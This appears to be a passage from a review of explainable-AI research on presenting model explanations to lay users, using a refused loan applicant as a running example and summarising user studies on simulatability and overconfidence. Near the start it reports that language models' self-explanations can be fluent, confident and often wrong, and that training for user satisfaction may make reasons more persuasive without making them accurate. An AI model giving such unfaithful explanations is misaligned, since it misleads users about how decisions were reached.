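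Longer answers are harder still. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined mistakes and other unusual behaviour in response to open-ended requests. Five other language models tried to predict what would change the behaviour, and the ordinary explanations helped none of them. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. This is discouraging because users are most likely to ask for an explanation when a chatbot does something strange.

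### How far to use fluent reasons

Written reasons can express contradictions, exceptions and combinations of conditions, which highlights can't, and lay users can ask follow-up questions about them. Written reasons can also be specific enough to test. For example, the answer to one changed question can disprove "I avoid taking active measures", while a highlighted word rarely implies a testable claim.

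The case against such reasons is that they can sound equally good whether or not they are true. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* suggests that training models to satisfy users may make their reasons more persuasive without making them more accurate. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly improved. A highlight that puzzles people at least doesn't give them false confidence.

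Builders can keep the fluent wording and get the content from the model's actual behaviour. Before answering the loan applicant, the chatbot could run the loan model on a few altered versions of the application and write, "With a debt of 6, the model would approve you. With a debt of 8, it would still refuse." Both statements are as easy to read as "your debt is too high". Such checks are harder for open-ended answers, because two replies can differ in wording but mean the same thing. If a chatbot can't run them, it can give reasons for and against its answer, and the builder can label these as arguments to consider, not as a record of how the model reached its answer.

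## Combining, ordering and presenting explanations

The bank could send the refused applicant a rule, a similar applicant's case, a list of how much each factor contributed to the decision, and several changes that would get her a loan. All of these explanations are true, but together they would probably confuse her, since income counts most in some comparisons and debt in others. The system's builder has to decide which explanation comes first, which ones she gets only on request, and whether to give her sentences, a chart or a form in which she can change the figures.

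### How much to show

A builder can shorten an explanation by leaving out parts of the model or by describing a simpler model. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested these approaches separately in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They call an explanation complete if it covers the whole system and sound if everything in it is true of the system. A letter that gives the exact points for debt but omits the other features is sound but incomplete. The surrogate "approve when income minus twice the debt is at least 28" is unsound because the model doesn't work that way.

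Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to songs a program had picked for them and read explanations of its choices on paper. The program found listeners with similar tastes, took artists from them, and used 100 decision trees to choose the songs. One version of the explanation was high in both completeness and soundness, and another was medium in both. A third described the real trees but left out the overview of the process. A fourth included the overview but replaced the 100 trees with a single test of one feature, such as loudness. The researchers scored people's understanding by counting their correct and incorrect statements about the program.

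People given the fullest version got three of the four highest scores, and most of those given the medium version were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overwhelm people and the medium one to work best. The sound but incomplete version also did badly. People given the complete but unsound version thought it was worth the effort, but they trusted it least. One of them couldn't see why the program "keeps going back" to loudness.

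Only four or five people used each version, so these are observations more than measurements. A researcher also asked participants about every song, in sessions of up to two hours, and few people will give a refusal letter that much attention.

Every participant at some point assumed the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program looked at lyrics. The applicant may likewise suspect that her age or postcode counted against her. A list of features won't rule this out for her unless it includes the word "only" to show that nothing else was used.

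A later study also favours detail. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed account of an AI system's training data. Some saw everything at once, and others saw it in steps (progressive disclosure). People preferred the detailed version and felt they understood more, although it took more mental effort. Showing it in steps did not effectively reduce the effort, but people felt they learned more. Anik's web page about the study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), reports instead that showing the details in steps kept effort about as low as a summary did, and that people preferred summaries. The published abstract deserves more weight, but with 32 people divided among four versions, neither account is strong evidence.

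The best argument for layering explanations is that many people stop reading early. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", and quotes an expert who complained of "30 plots slapped down" in front of people. It recommends a short core explanation that users can expand. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes such a system, with a plain summary first, then the passages that influenced the decision, then a ranked list of features. Its researchers had not yet tested it with users.

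The study of song recommendations suggests putting the general overview in a deeper layer. People almost always looked at the explanation of the particular song and seldom at the overview. But half of those who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the concrete case and letting people "drill up" to the general account.

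### What comes first

The applicant wants to know why the model refused her and what she can do about it. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared explanations that answer these two questions in smart homes, where rules control devices. Its 17 participants preferred a plain cause when they were short of time and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. An applicant reading a refusal letter is likely to want the cause first and the remedy soon after.

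A counterfactual may also be confusing on its own. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, people given counterfactuals reported understanding their explanations less well than people given feature-based ones. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they lacked any reasoning. The complaint is fair, since a rule gives the conditions for a refusal but not why they matter.

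Theorists often recommend explanations that contrast the decision with an alternative and select only a few causes. Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested this advice with six styles of explanation and several written scenarios, one of which was a refused loan. For the applicant, contrasts could take these forms:

- With a hypothetical version of herself: "With a debt of 6, you would have got the loan."
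- With someone else: "An applicant with your income and time in the job but a debt of 5 got the loan."
- With her own past: "A year ago, you had just started your job, but your debt was only 5, and the model would have approved you."

The other styles were a complete list of causes and two kinds of comparison with people who had the same outcome. Overall, contrasts were not the most preferred or most understandable explanations. Ratings depended on the situation, the person's characteristics and how much effort the explanation took. These ratings were opinions about imagined decisions, so they don't show which style teaches people most. They are still a good reason to ask users what they expected and choose the contrast from their answers, as the question-bank method does, instead of assuming that any contrast will help.

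Some information shouldn't be in a deeper layer. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that the second clears up a misconception the first is likely to cause, without repeating the first. If the letter states that debt was the main reason, the applicant may conclude that a raise wouldn't help. An applicant who believes this has no reason to open another layer, so the correction has to be next to the statement that causes the misconception. It also has to be explicit, because participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues kept their first reading even with all the right answers on the screen.

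Bove's doctoral thesis (2023) deals with the same difficulty, that people can misread a list of features even when it is consistent. It looks at how to add context to the features and guide people through them without giving too much information at once. For the applicant, a little context could be enough: "Debt of 10 thousand (applicants who only just passed: 8 thousand on average)."

### Words or graphics

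Software usually shows feature attributions as bars and rules and counterfactuals as text, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the type of explanation or to its format. An online experiment with 280 people varied the two independently. Half of the participants worked with a model that predicted obesity from people's habits, and the other half with one that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For each model, 20 people saw each of the six combinations of explanation type and format (bar chart or bulleted list), and another 20 saw no explanation.

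In each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, and ticked the features they thought the AI had used. They could then change their prediction. Rules helped participants identify these features best. For obesity, typically 90 per cent of the features ticked by participants who saw a rule were in the rule. The figure was over 50 per cent for attributions and about 30 per cent for counterfactuals, which did no better than no explanation.

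The format mattered less, and its effects were clear only for obesity. There, people picked out more of the relevant features from rules and attributions when these were text, and from counterfactuals when these were charts. Charts also raised people's confidence in their predictions. How well people thought they understood the AI did not correlate with how well they did on the ticking task.

Ticking features is a limited test of understanding, because people can copy them from the explanation. It also disadvantages counterfactual explanations. "With a debt of 6, you would have got the loan" mentions only debt, so a reader who also ticks income loses marks, even though the model uses income. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people can easily pick the features out of a written rule, but it doesn't show that they could predict the model's decision in the next case.

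According to *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), a 2022 study by Le and colleagues also favoured graphical counterfactuals, which improved people's performance and their judgement of when to trust the AI slightly more than written ones did. A counterfactual is easy to draw because it compares two values. The applicant could see a line for debt with marks at 10, labelled "you now", and 6, labelled "limit for approval".

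Text may have an advantage for rules only because stacked bars are a poor way to draw them. In an experiment on rule layouts with 338 people, participants were fastest when the display put each feature in the same position in every rule and drew its conditions as graphics, with no loss of accuracy or confidence. A single rule in a letter doesn't need this layout, but a loan officer comparing ten rules would probably benefit from it.

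The layout of the text matters too. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. People found text split into structured parts easier to read than one continuous passage, and they reported understanding the AI equally well with both. But they were less satisfied with a structured explanation that appeared only when the system judged it necessary than with continuous text that was always there.

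### Letting people try changes

An interactive explanation lets users change the input and watch the output. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 199 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. The model sorted applicants to a graduate school into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 features. Some participants could only browse fixed cases, while others could change a case's features. In half of the versions, a chart showed how the weighted features added up to the decision. A fifth group of participants got only a list of the features.

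Each participant answered 12 questions about the model, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions were about features whose names the researchers had hidden, so that participants couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about admissions. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

| What people could use | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes taken |
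|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed cases | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed cases with a chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable case | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable case with a chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four explanations significantly improved people's scores, but the improvement from fixed cases alone was not significant, which fits the concern that people learn little from bare examples. They also say interactivity added two correct answers, while the averages in the table give a gain of 1.5 to 1.8. The larger figure appears to come from a baseline that combines the group with fixed cases and the group with only the list.

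Interactivity still helped more than the chart did, but part of the gain may not be learning. The times include using the tool to answer the questions, and someone with an adjustable case could enter the figures from a question and read off the result. Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong. There was no evidence that the benefit depended on education or technical knowledge, which is encouraging for lay users. None of the explanations changed how much people trusted the model.

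In the team's design workshops, one person who tried an early version couldn't tell whether the tool had registered a change, so the designers made the decision visibly reload after every adjustment, even if it stayed the same. A loan form would need something similar, because lowering the applicant's debt from 10 to 8 still gives a refusal. Showing the score as well as the decision would solve this, since the applicant would see her score rise from 22 to 26.

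### Taking the explanation away

An adjustable form can answer the applicant's questions for as long as she has it in front of her. A scaffold has to leave her able to answer them without it, and teachers who use worked examples do this by fading, which means gradually handing the steps over to the learner. In backward fading, the last step goes first. A trainee loan officer learning to anticipate the loan model could get this series:

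| Applicant (income, debt, years) | What the screen shows | What the trainee supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 1 | 40 − 20 + 2 = 22, so the model refuses | Nothing |
| 50, 12, 4 | 50 − 24 + 8 = 34 | The decision |
| 45, 9, 1 | 45 − 18 + 2 | The total and the decision |
| 38, 5, 2 | 38 − 10 | The points for time in the job, the total and the decision |
| 44, 8, 3 | Nothing | Everything |

Removing one step at a time means the trainee never has to do much more than she has just seen done. It also lets the builder see where the trainee goes wrong. If she answers 30 for the fourth applicant, she has probably counted two years as two points instead of four, and the screen can show that step again for the next case. Without such checks, fading may remove the help before she is ready.

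In their house-price study, Röber and colleagues took everything away at once, and the groups then did equally well. The study doesn't show what would have happened if the explanations had instead become shorter from one house to the next.

Designers can also show an explanation without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they made better decisions than without help but learned nothing. This was also true when they made their own choice before seeing the AI's. When they saw only the explanation and had to reach the decision themselves, they made better decisions and also learned.

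Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think harder about the explanation when it didn't come with an answer. The second row of the trainee's table likewise gives her the points and leaves the decision to her. However, the study's participants were learning about nutrition, while a loan trainee would be learning about a model, so the benefit may not be the same.

Explanations can also be partial. de Jong, Paananen and Tag gave people AI suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network and for correcting written English, with either no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, although the results varied with task difficulty and how much people enjoy thinking hard.

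These methods suit people who see many cases. The applicant gets one letter and has a right to know the decision, so the bank can't fade her explanation or hide the outcome. It can offer her a little optional practice at the end.

### The loan explanation in three layers

The applicant's explanation can leave out the rule, which is more useful to a loan officer who wants to recognize refusals quickly, and the neighbour, whose details are private. The first layer is the letter itself:

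> Our model refused your application. You scored 22 points and need at least 30 for a loan. Your debt accounts for half of the points you are missing compared with applicants who only just passed. The model would approve you if your debt were 5.5 thousand instead of 10 thousand and your income and time in the job stayed the same. Other changes could work too.

The decision comes first for readers who stop after one sentence. The score shows her how far she was from approval. The reason and the change are side by side because people tend to treat a reason as advice, and this reason doesn't include an amount. A debt of 6 would be low enough for the model, so 5.5 gives her a small margin. The last sentence is meant to stop her from concluding that only debt matters.

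The second layer opens when she selects "How did the model work out my score?":

> The model uses only your income, your debt and your years in the job. Each thousand of income adds 1 point, each thousand of debt takes away 2, and each year in the job adds 2. For you, this gives 40 − 20 + 2 = 22. You could also pass with an income of 49, or with an income of 45 and a debt of 8.

This layer is complete and sound, and also serves as a worked example. It comes second because it takes more effort to read and she can act on the letter without it. Few real models have a formula this short. For a more complex model, the builder could start with an invented case that was approved and change it step by step until it matches hers, with a note that the steps apply only to these two cases.

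In the third layer, she can change her own figures in a form that displays the score and the decision. It starts with a question:

> Suppose you stay in your job for another year and bring your debt down to 7 thousand. Your income still gives you 40 points, and your debt now takes away 14. How many points does your time in the job add, and would the model approve you?

The answers are 4 points and yes, with a score of exactly 30. The form comes last because it takes the most time and because she needs the second layer's point values to answer the question. She can skip the question and go straight to the form, since someone who only wants to check a repayment plan shouldn't have to take a quiz first.

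## Testing whether people understand the system better

The practice question at the end of the loan explanation is a small test of understanding. An applicant who correctly predicts that the model would approve her with a debt of 7 and two years in the job may have learned how the model works, or she may have guessed, because there are only two possible answers. To find out whether the explanation helps, the bank has to put many such questions to many people, including some who haven't seen it.

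Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of simulation test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and they trace both to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In a forward test, people predict the model's output for a new case. In a counterfactual test, they see a case with its output and predict the output for a changed version. In the original proposal, people make the change themselves, for instance by altering one of the applicant's figures until they think the model would approve her. This is closer to what a refused applicant has to do, but harder to run on a large scale.

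### Setting up a fair test

A bank that wants to compare explanations of its loan model could proceed like this, borrowing the numbers of cases from Hase and Bansal:

1. Divide the participants into groups at random. One group gets no explanations, and each of the others gets one form.
2. Show everyone the same 16 past applicants with the model's decisions. The explanation groups also see why the model made each decision.
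3. Take all of this away and show 32 new applicants. Everyone predicts every decision and gets no feedback.
4. Show a further set of applicants with their decisions, each next to a version with changed figures. The explanation groups see explanations of the original decisions. Everyone predicts the decision on the changed version.
5. Compare the groups' percentages of correct predictions, separately for the forward and counterfactual tests.

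The applicants in the third step have to be new because people can remember decisions they have already seen. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases they explained. The explanation also must not reveal the decision. The loan letter contains the sentence "You scored 22 points and need at least 30", so anyone who read it beside a test case could copy the decision. LIME explanations often have the same fault, since they include the model's predicted probability.

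Leaks are harder to spot in a counterfactual test. If people have read in the explanation that a debt of 6 would get the applicant a loan, "What if her debt were 6?" tests only whether they read it. A better question is "What if her income were 45 and her debt 8?" (she would score 31 and be approved). A rule table or formula for the whole model can stay on the screen because people still have to apply it. A good test score shows that they can use the explanation. The bank needs a second round without it to find out what they have learned.

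The model approved 140 of the 200 applicants in the bank's records, so if the test cases had the same mix, a participant who always answered "approve" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Half of the test cases should therefore be refusals, and half of the changes in the counterfactual test should alter the decision.

The test cases should also be balanced between the model's correct and incorrect decisions. If the model correctly predicts whether applicants will repay in 80 per cent of cases, a participant who judges borrowers perfectly would match its decisions 80 per cent of the time while knowing nothing about it. If the model is wrong about half of the test cases, that participant would match only 50 per cent. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of all four combinations of output and correctness. For the bank, this would mean eight applicants in each of four groups: approved and repaid,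 approved and defaulted, refused but would have repaid, and refused and would have defaulted. The bank can fill the last two groups only with people it lent to before it had the model. It should also tell participants about the balance, or they will reasonably expect the model to be right most of the time.

Participants have to answer every question, because otherwise narrow explanations look better than they are. The three-condition refusal rule covers 9 per cent of past applicants and is right about all of them. A participant using this rule would score 100 per cent if she could skip the other applicants, but about 55 per cent on average if she had to toss a coin for the remaining 91 per cent.

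Hase and Bansal had the same participants predict a set of cases before and after seeing explanations, rather than comparing separate groups. This removes differences between people, so the study needs fewer participants, and they credit any improvement to the explanations. But the participants had also studied the examples a second time and answered the same questions twice. A group that goes through both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

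### How many people to test

Suppose the people who saw an explanation average 70 per cent and those who didn't average 60. Whether this 10-point gain could be luck depends on how much individuals differ. If the standard deviation in each group is 15 points, about two thirds of people score within 15 points of their group's average, and the margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × 15 × √(2 ÷ people per group)

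With 30 people per group, the margin of error is 7.7 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 18. The explanation probably helps, though perhaps only slightly. With 15 people per group, the margin is 11 points and the interval runs from −1 to 21, which includes zero, so the same gain could easily be due to chance.

A study with 30 people per group would miss a true gain of 10 points about a quarter of the time. Reducing this to a fifth takes about 37 people per group. To detect a gain of 5 points equally reliably, the bank would need about 140 per group. It should plan for the 5-point gain if it wants to compare two explanations with each other, since both may help and the difference between them may be small.

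Asking each person more questions cannot replace recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. Thirty people who give 20 answers each therefore do not provide 600 independent results. A longer test measures each person more precisely. For someone whose true accuracy is 70 per cent, chance alone gives their score a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on 20 questions and 7 on 40.

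The standard deviation of scores is hard to guess in advance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a forward simulation study with about 50 people per group, assumed 17.3 points, the value if all scores between 35 and 95 per cent were equally likely. The actual figure was 23.7 in the group with the best explanations. A small pilot could have given some warning of this.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can predict correctly without using the explanation, in which case their success doesn't show that the explanation would help anybody. The same concern applies to comparisons between explanations of language models' own answers, such as the comparison in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) between feature attributions put into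 words and reasons that the model writes itself.

### Five methods and two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted either whether a neural network would judge a film review positive or negative, or whether another would predict that a person earned over $50,000. They saw one of five kinds of explanation:

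- LIME, with up to five weighted features
- Anchors, which gives an if-then rule
- a prototype, which is a similar case from the training data, with the features that made it similar
- a "decision boundary" explanation, which edits the case step by step until the output flips
- a combination of all four

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

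| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are about 8 to 13 points either way. Only LIME's 11-point gain on the income data and the prototypes' 10-point gain on the counterfactual test are statistically significant. The combination gave no clear gain anywhere, although its 7-point gain on the counterfactual test may be real.

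Even the two significant results are fragile. About one in a table of twenty comparisons would look significant by luck. Hase and Bansal had 39 completed tests for ten pairings of explanation and data, so each pairing had about four people. The prototype explanation also comes from a network that classifies by comparing cases with prototypes, so the prototype group was predicting a different model than the LIME group was.

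Individual questions help show why explanations fail. The network judged one review, which called a film "bittersweet", to be positive. It judged the review negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Only 7 of 13 people predicted the second judgment after reading explanations. The Anchors rule consisted only of the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the new version. LIME gave tiny weights to the three changed words, which suggested that changing them would make no difference.

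For another review, five out of six people who used LIME or prototypes answered correctly, up from three before. The edit had kept the review's positive words and replaced the main negative word with a similar one. A reader could see from the explanation that nothing important had changed.

### Rules and examples for insulin advice

The loan applicant might learn from a rule that debt decided her case but still not know whether a debt of 9 would be low enough. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested these two kinds of knowledge separately. Dutch adults of varied ages and education imagined that they had type 1 diabetes. An invented system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on circumstances such as exercise, sleep and temperature.

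The rule explanations gave the condition that led to the advice and the condition that would have changed it. The example explanations described two similar past situations, one with the same advice and one with different advice. A third group got no explanation. Each of the two experiments had 45 people, or 15 per group.

In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new ones, predicted the advice for each and named the factor that would decide it. Participants who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor than those who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples were no better than no explanation for this task. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

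The study had too few people to conclude that rules don't help with prediction at all. With 15 people per group, even a sizeable gain can fail to reach significance. The published statistics don't settle the matter, because the paper prints the same test value for both measures, and it can't be right for the non-significant one. The advice may also have been too easy to guess, since even without explanations people named the decisive factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

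Participants themselves complained that they couldn't apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule existed. A person who understands why exercise calls for less insulin can make a sensible guess about an unfamiliar activity instead of relying on a remembered threshold.

The second experiment, with 45 different people, tested how explanations affect decisions. The system was now right only two times in three, which participants could learn from feedback on 18 practice decisions. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice on the screen, along with an explanation if their group received one. Both explanation groups followed the advice significantly more often than the group without explanations, whether or not the advice was correct, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

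The evidence is much stronger for examples than for rules. The result for rules only just reached significance. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time, and they acknowledge that including this person would have changed the outcome.

### Rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger comparison of two ways to explain a whole model, a decision tree and a list of weights. People multiply the weights by the feature values and add up the results, as in the loan formula. Both explanations were surrogates for a neural network, and they agreed with it on 90 per cent of the cases in the study. The networks used six features to classify either wines by their chemistry or mushrooms by their appearance. One group of people saw trees, another saw weights, and a third saw a tree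 in some trials and weights in others.

The 340 online participants made 40 forward predictions, with feedback after each. In 40 further trials, they changed one feature to try to reverse the network's output. The explanation was on the screen in only some trials, so the study could separate the effect of reading an explanation from that of remembering it.

People correctly predicted 74.8 per cent of the wine outputs and 78.7 per cent of the mushroom outputs with the tree on the screen, and 63.9 per cent of both without it. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. People shown weights did not score significantly differently with and without the explanation. On wine, they remembered better than the tree group, scoring 72.3 per cent without the explanation. On mushrooms, the tree group did better while the explanation was visible, scoring 78.7 per cent against 65.6 per cent for the weights group.

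Reversing the output was much harder. On wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time and people with trees 26.8 per cent. The groups didn't differ significantly on mushrooms. Using deeper trees, or six weights instead of three, made no significant difference to accuracy.

Everyone in the study saw explanations at some point. In the trials without one, people were recalling an explanation from earlier trials, and they had also had feedback to learn from. The study therefore can't show how much either form of explanation adds to watching the network at work. Its participants also don't represent everyone who might receive such an explanation, because a comprehension check that Bin Rawshan and colleagues call straightforward excluded another 300 people, almost half of those who took it.

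To find out how people reason with these explanations, the researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud, and identified seven strategies. Three were for predicting an output. For the loan applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and four years in the job, they would look like this:

- Rough calculation: 50 minus about 25, plus 8, is a little over 30, so the model approves.
- Impression: her income is high, which counts for her, and so is her debt, which counts against her. On balance, the model probably approves.
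- Following the tree: start at the top, compare her figures with each threshold, and read off the decision at the end.

The other four strategies were for changing an output. People could calculate the necessary change from the weights, estimate it by feel, move a feature's value across a threshold in the tree, or repeat a change from an earlier trial.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then built a computer simulation of a person who has limited memory and chooses strategies by weighing accuracy against time. They fitted it to each participant's answers. It reproduced the groups' forward accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.91, and their counterfactual accuracy less well, at 0.72. According to the simulation, people given trees repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of counterfactual trials, a strategy that was quick but the least accurate. Because this figure is an estimate from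 a simulation, it is more a guide to what to look for in a user test than a finding about behaviour.

A second likely reason for the trees' poor results on wine is that people with trees tended to make small changes, probably because they remembered a threshold and moved just past it. The surrogate tree agreed with the network on 90 per cent of cases, but its thresholds are different, so a change that flips the tree's output may not change the network's. In the simulation, moving further past the threshold improved accuracy.

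### Why different studies have different winners

A survey of user studies cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. The details of the tests help explain much of this inconsistency.

The shape of the data partly explains this. Weights suit a model that adds up its features, such as the loan model, while a rule is better at stating an exception, such as the bank's extra penalty for large debts combined with short employment. Similarly, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that relationships in the mushroom data were less linear than in the wine data, which suits a tree. However, one of the mushroom trees was slightly smaller than its wine counterpart, so size may have contributed.

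The test question can also favour one form of explanation. Rules name the deciding factors, so they unsurprisingly did best when van der Waa and colleagues asked people to name those factors. The questions in the text and graphics experiment and the range study gave rules and ranges a similar advantage. These results are real, but they partly reflect whether the explanation contained the answer. A builder should test which form helps with questions users will face, even if those questions put the builder's preferred form at a disadvantage.

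Memory matters when people have to answer questions without the explanation in front of them. Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't look back at the explained examples during the forward test, and some reported trouble retaining what they had learned. Prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was next to the question. Scores with trees were 11 to 15 points lower when people had to rely on memory. For a bank, whether memory matters depends on the user. A loan officer can keep a tree on her desk, but an applicant deciding whether to borrow for a new car probably won't have the letter containing the explanation to hand.

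Hase and Bansal required participants to have a technical background because the explanations involved conditional probabilities and other quantitative ideas. LIME's 11-point gain therefore comes from people who could read a table of weights with an intercept, and there's no reason to assume that ordinary applicants would gain as much. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that novices usually gain less from explanations than experts do. It also cites a study in which novices were more prone to "illusory satisfaction", so it is risky to rely on their opinion of an explanation.

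The studies also differ in what they compare an explanation with. Hase and Bansal compared people's scores before and after they saw explanations, and van der Waa and colleagues included a group without explanations. *Rules or Weights?* mainly compared two forms of explanation, as did the test of adjusted comparables for house prices. One form can do better than another and still be no better than showing people only the model's outputs.

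### Correct explanations that many people can't use

When people fail a simulation test, the explanation may be at fault, especially if it comes from a surrogate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested whether more accurate explanations solve this problem. Its 200 participants, all with degrees, saw jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. In each curve, one short stretch contained the deciding feature, a peak for one class and a valley for the other. A heatmap highlighted this stretch, but for three of the four groups the highlight was partly in the wrong place. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

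| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The highlight's accuracy clearly affected how well people did, but once it was 30 per cent off, they did little better than guessing, and making it worse had no further effect. The difference between the two best versions was inconclusive, with an interval from about 15 points worse to 2 points better.

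The 51 participants who saw the correct heatmaps averaged 69 per cent, but 23 of them got at least 16 of 20 right, while many of the others were close to chance. Builders should always look at individual scores, because an explanation that teaches only half of its readers needs different improvements from one that helps everybody a little. Some participants may not have understood the format. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighted areas, not the shape of the curve beneath.

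People who predicted well couldn't always state the rule correctly, either. Of the 23 who predicted well from correct heatmaps, 12 could name the deciding feature, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have recognized the right shapes without being able to describe them, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. A loan test could usefully ask trainees both to predict the model's decisions and to say what they are based on. A trainee who predicts well but wrongly believes that the model uses age could give an applicant a false reason for her refusal.

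No group saw the curves without a heatmap, so the study doesn't show whether the bad heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. The study also used no real AI. The researchers generated the curves and classes themselves, which let them control the accuracy of the explanations exactly, but errors in real explanations are unlikely to be so regular.

### Ratings and the feeling of understanding

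Many studies ask people whether they understand the system instead of testing their predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 59 per cent of people shown correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those shown the worst heatmaps, whose predictions were close to chance. People's ratings of their own understanding were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy when the explanations were fully correct, and hardly at all otherwise. So a builder who doesn't know how good an explanation is can't find out by asking users to rate their understanding.

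Hase and Bansal's participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had reached its output. They rated LIME and the combination highest for both kinds of data. On the income data, LIME produced the largest gain in prediction accuracy in the study, while the combination produced almost none. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anything from a 3-point drop to a 5-point rise in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove ratings and correct predictions are unconnected.

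In the first insulin experiment, people who had seen rules rated their understanding higher than people who had seen no explanation did. Across all participants, however, rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007).

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar gap among 286 people who answered common-sense questions with help from a virtual assistant. They compared seven kinds of explanation, including decision trees, similar cases and counterfactuals, with no explanation. Counterfactuals got the highest average rating for explainability, and probability scores were rated significantly lower than every other kind. But the number of questions people answered correctly didn't differ significantly between the groups. Individual ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy and 0.56 with trust in the assistant,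 which suggests that people who rate an explanation highly are mostly expressing trust. Participants didn't have to predict what the assistant would do, so the study is better evidence about ratings than about understanding.

Part of the gap exists because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same illusion in people using SHAP.

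Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, along with a model's prediction of how likely each borrower was to default. Colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and people could enter an invented request to see the model's prediction for it. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. One study had 107 people working alone online, and the other had 40 people working under supervision.

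| When people rated their understanding | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting new cases | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Online participants answered 2.66 correctly on average and supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. These scores were better than chance but poor for people who had rated their own understanding above the middle of the scale. By the end, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

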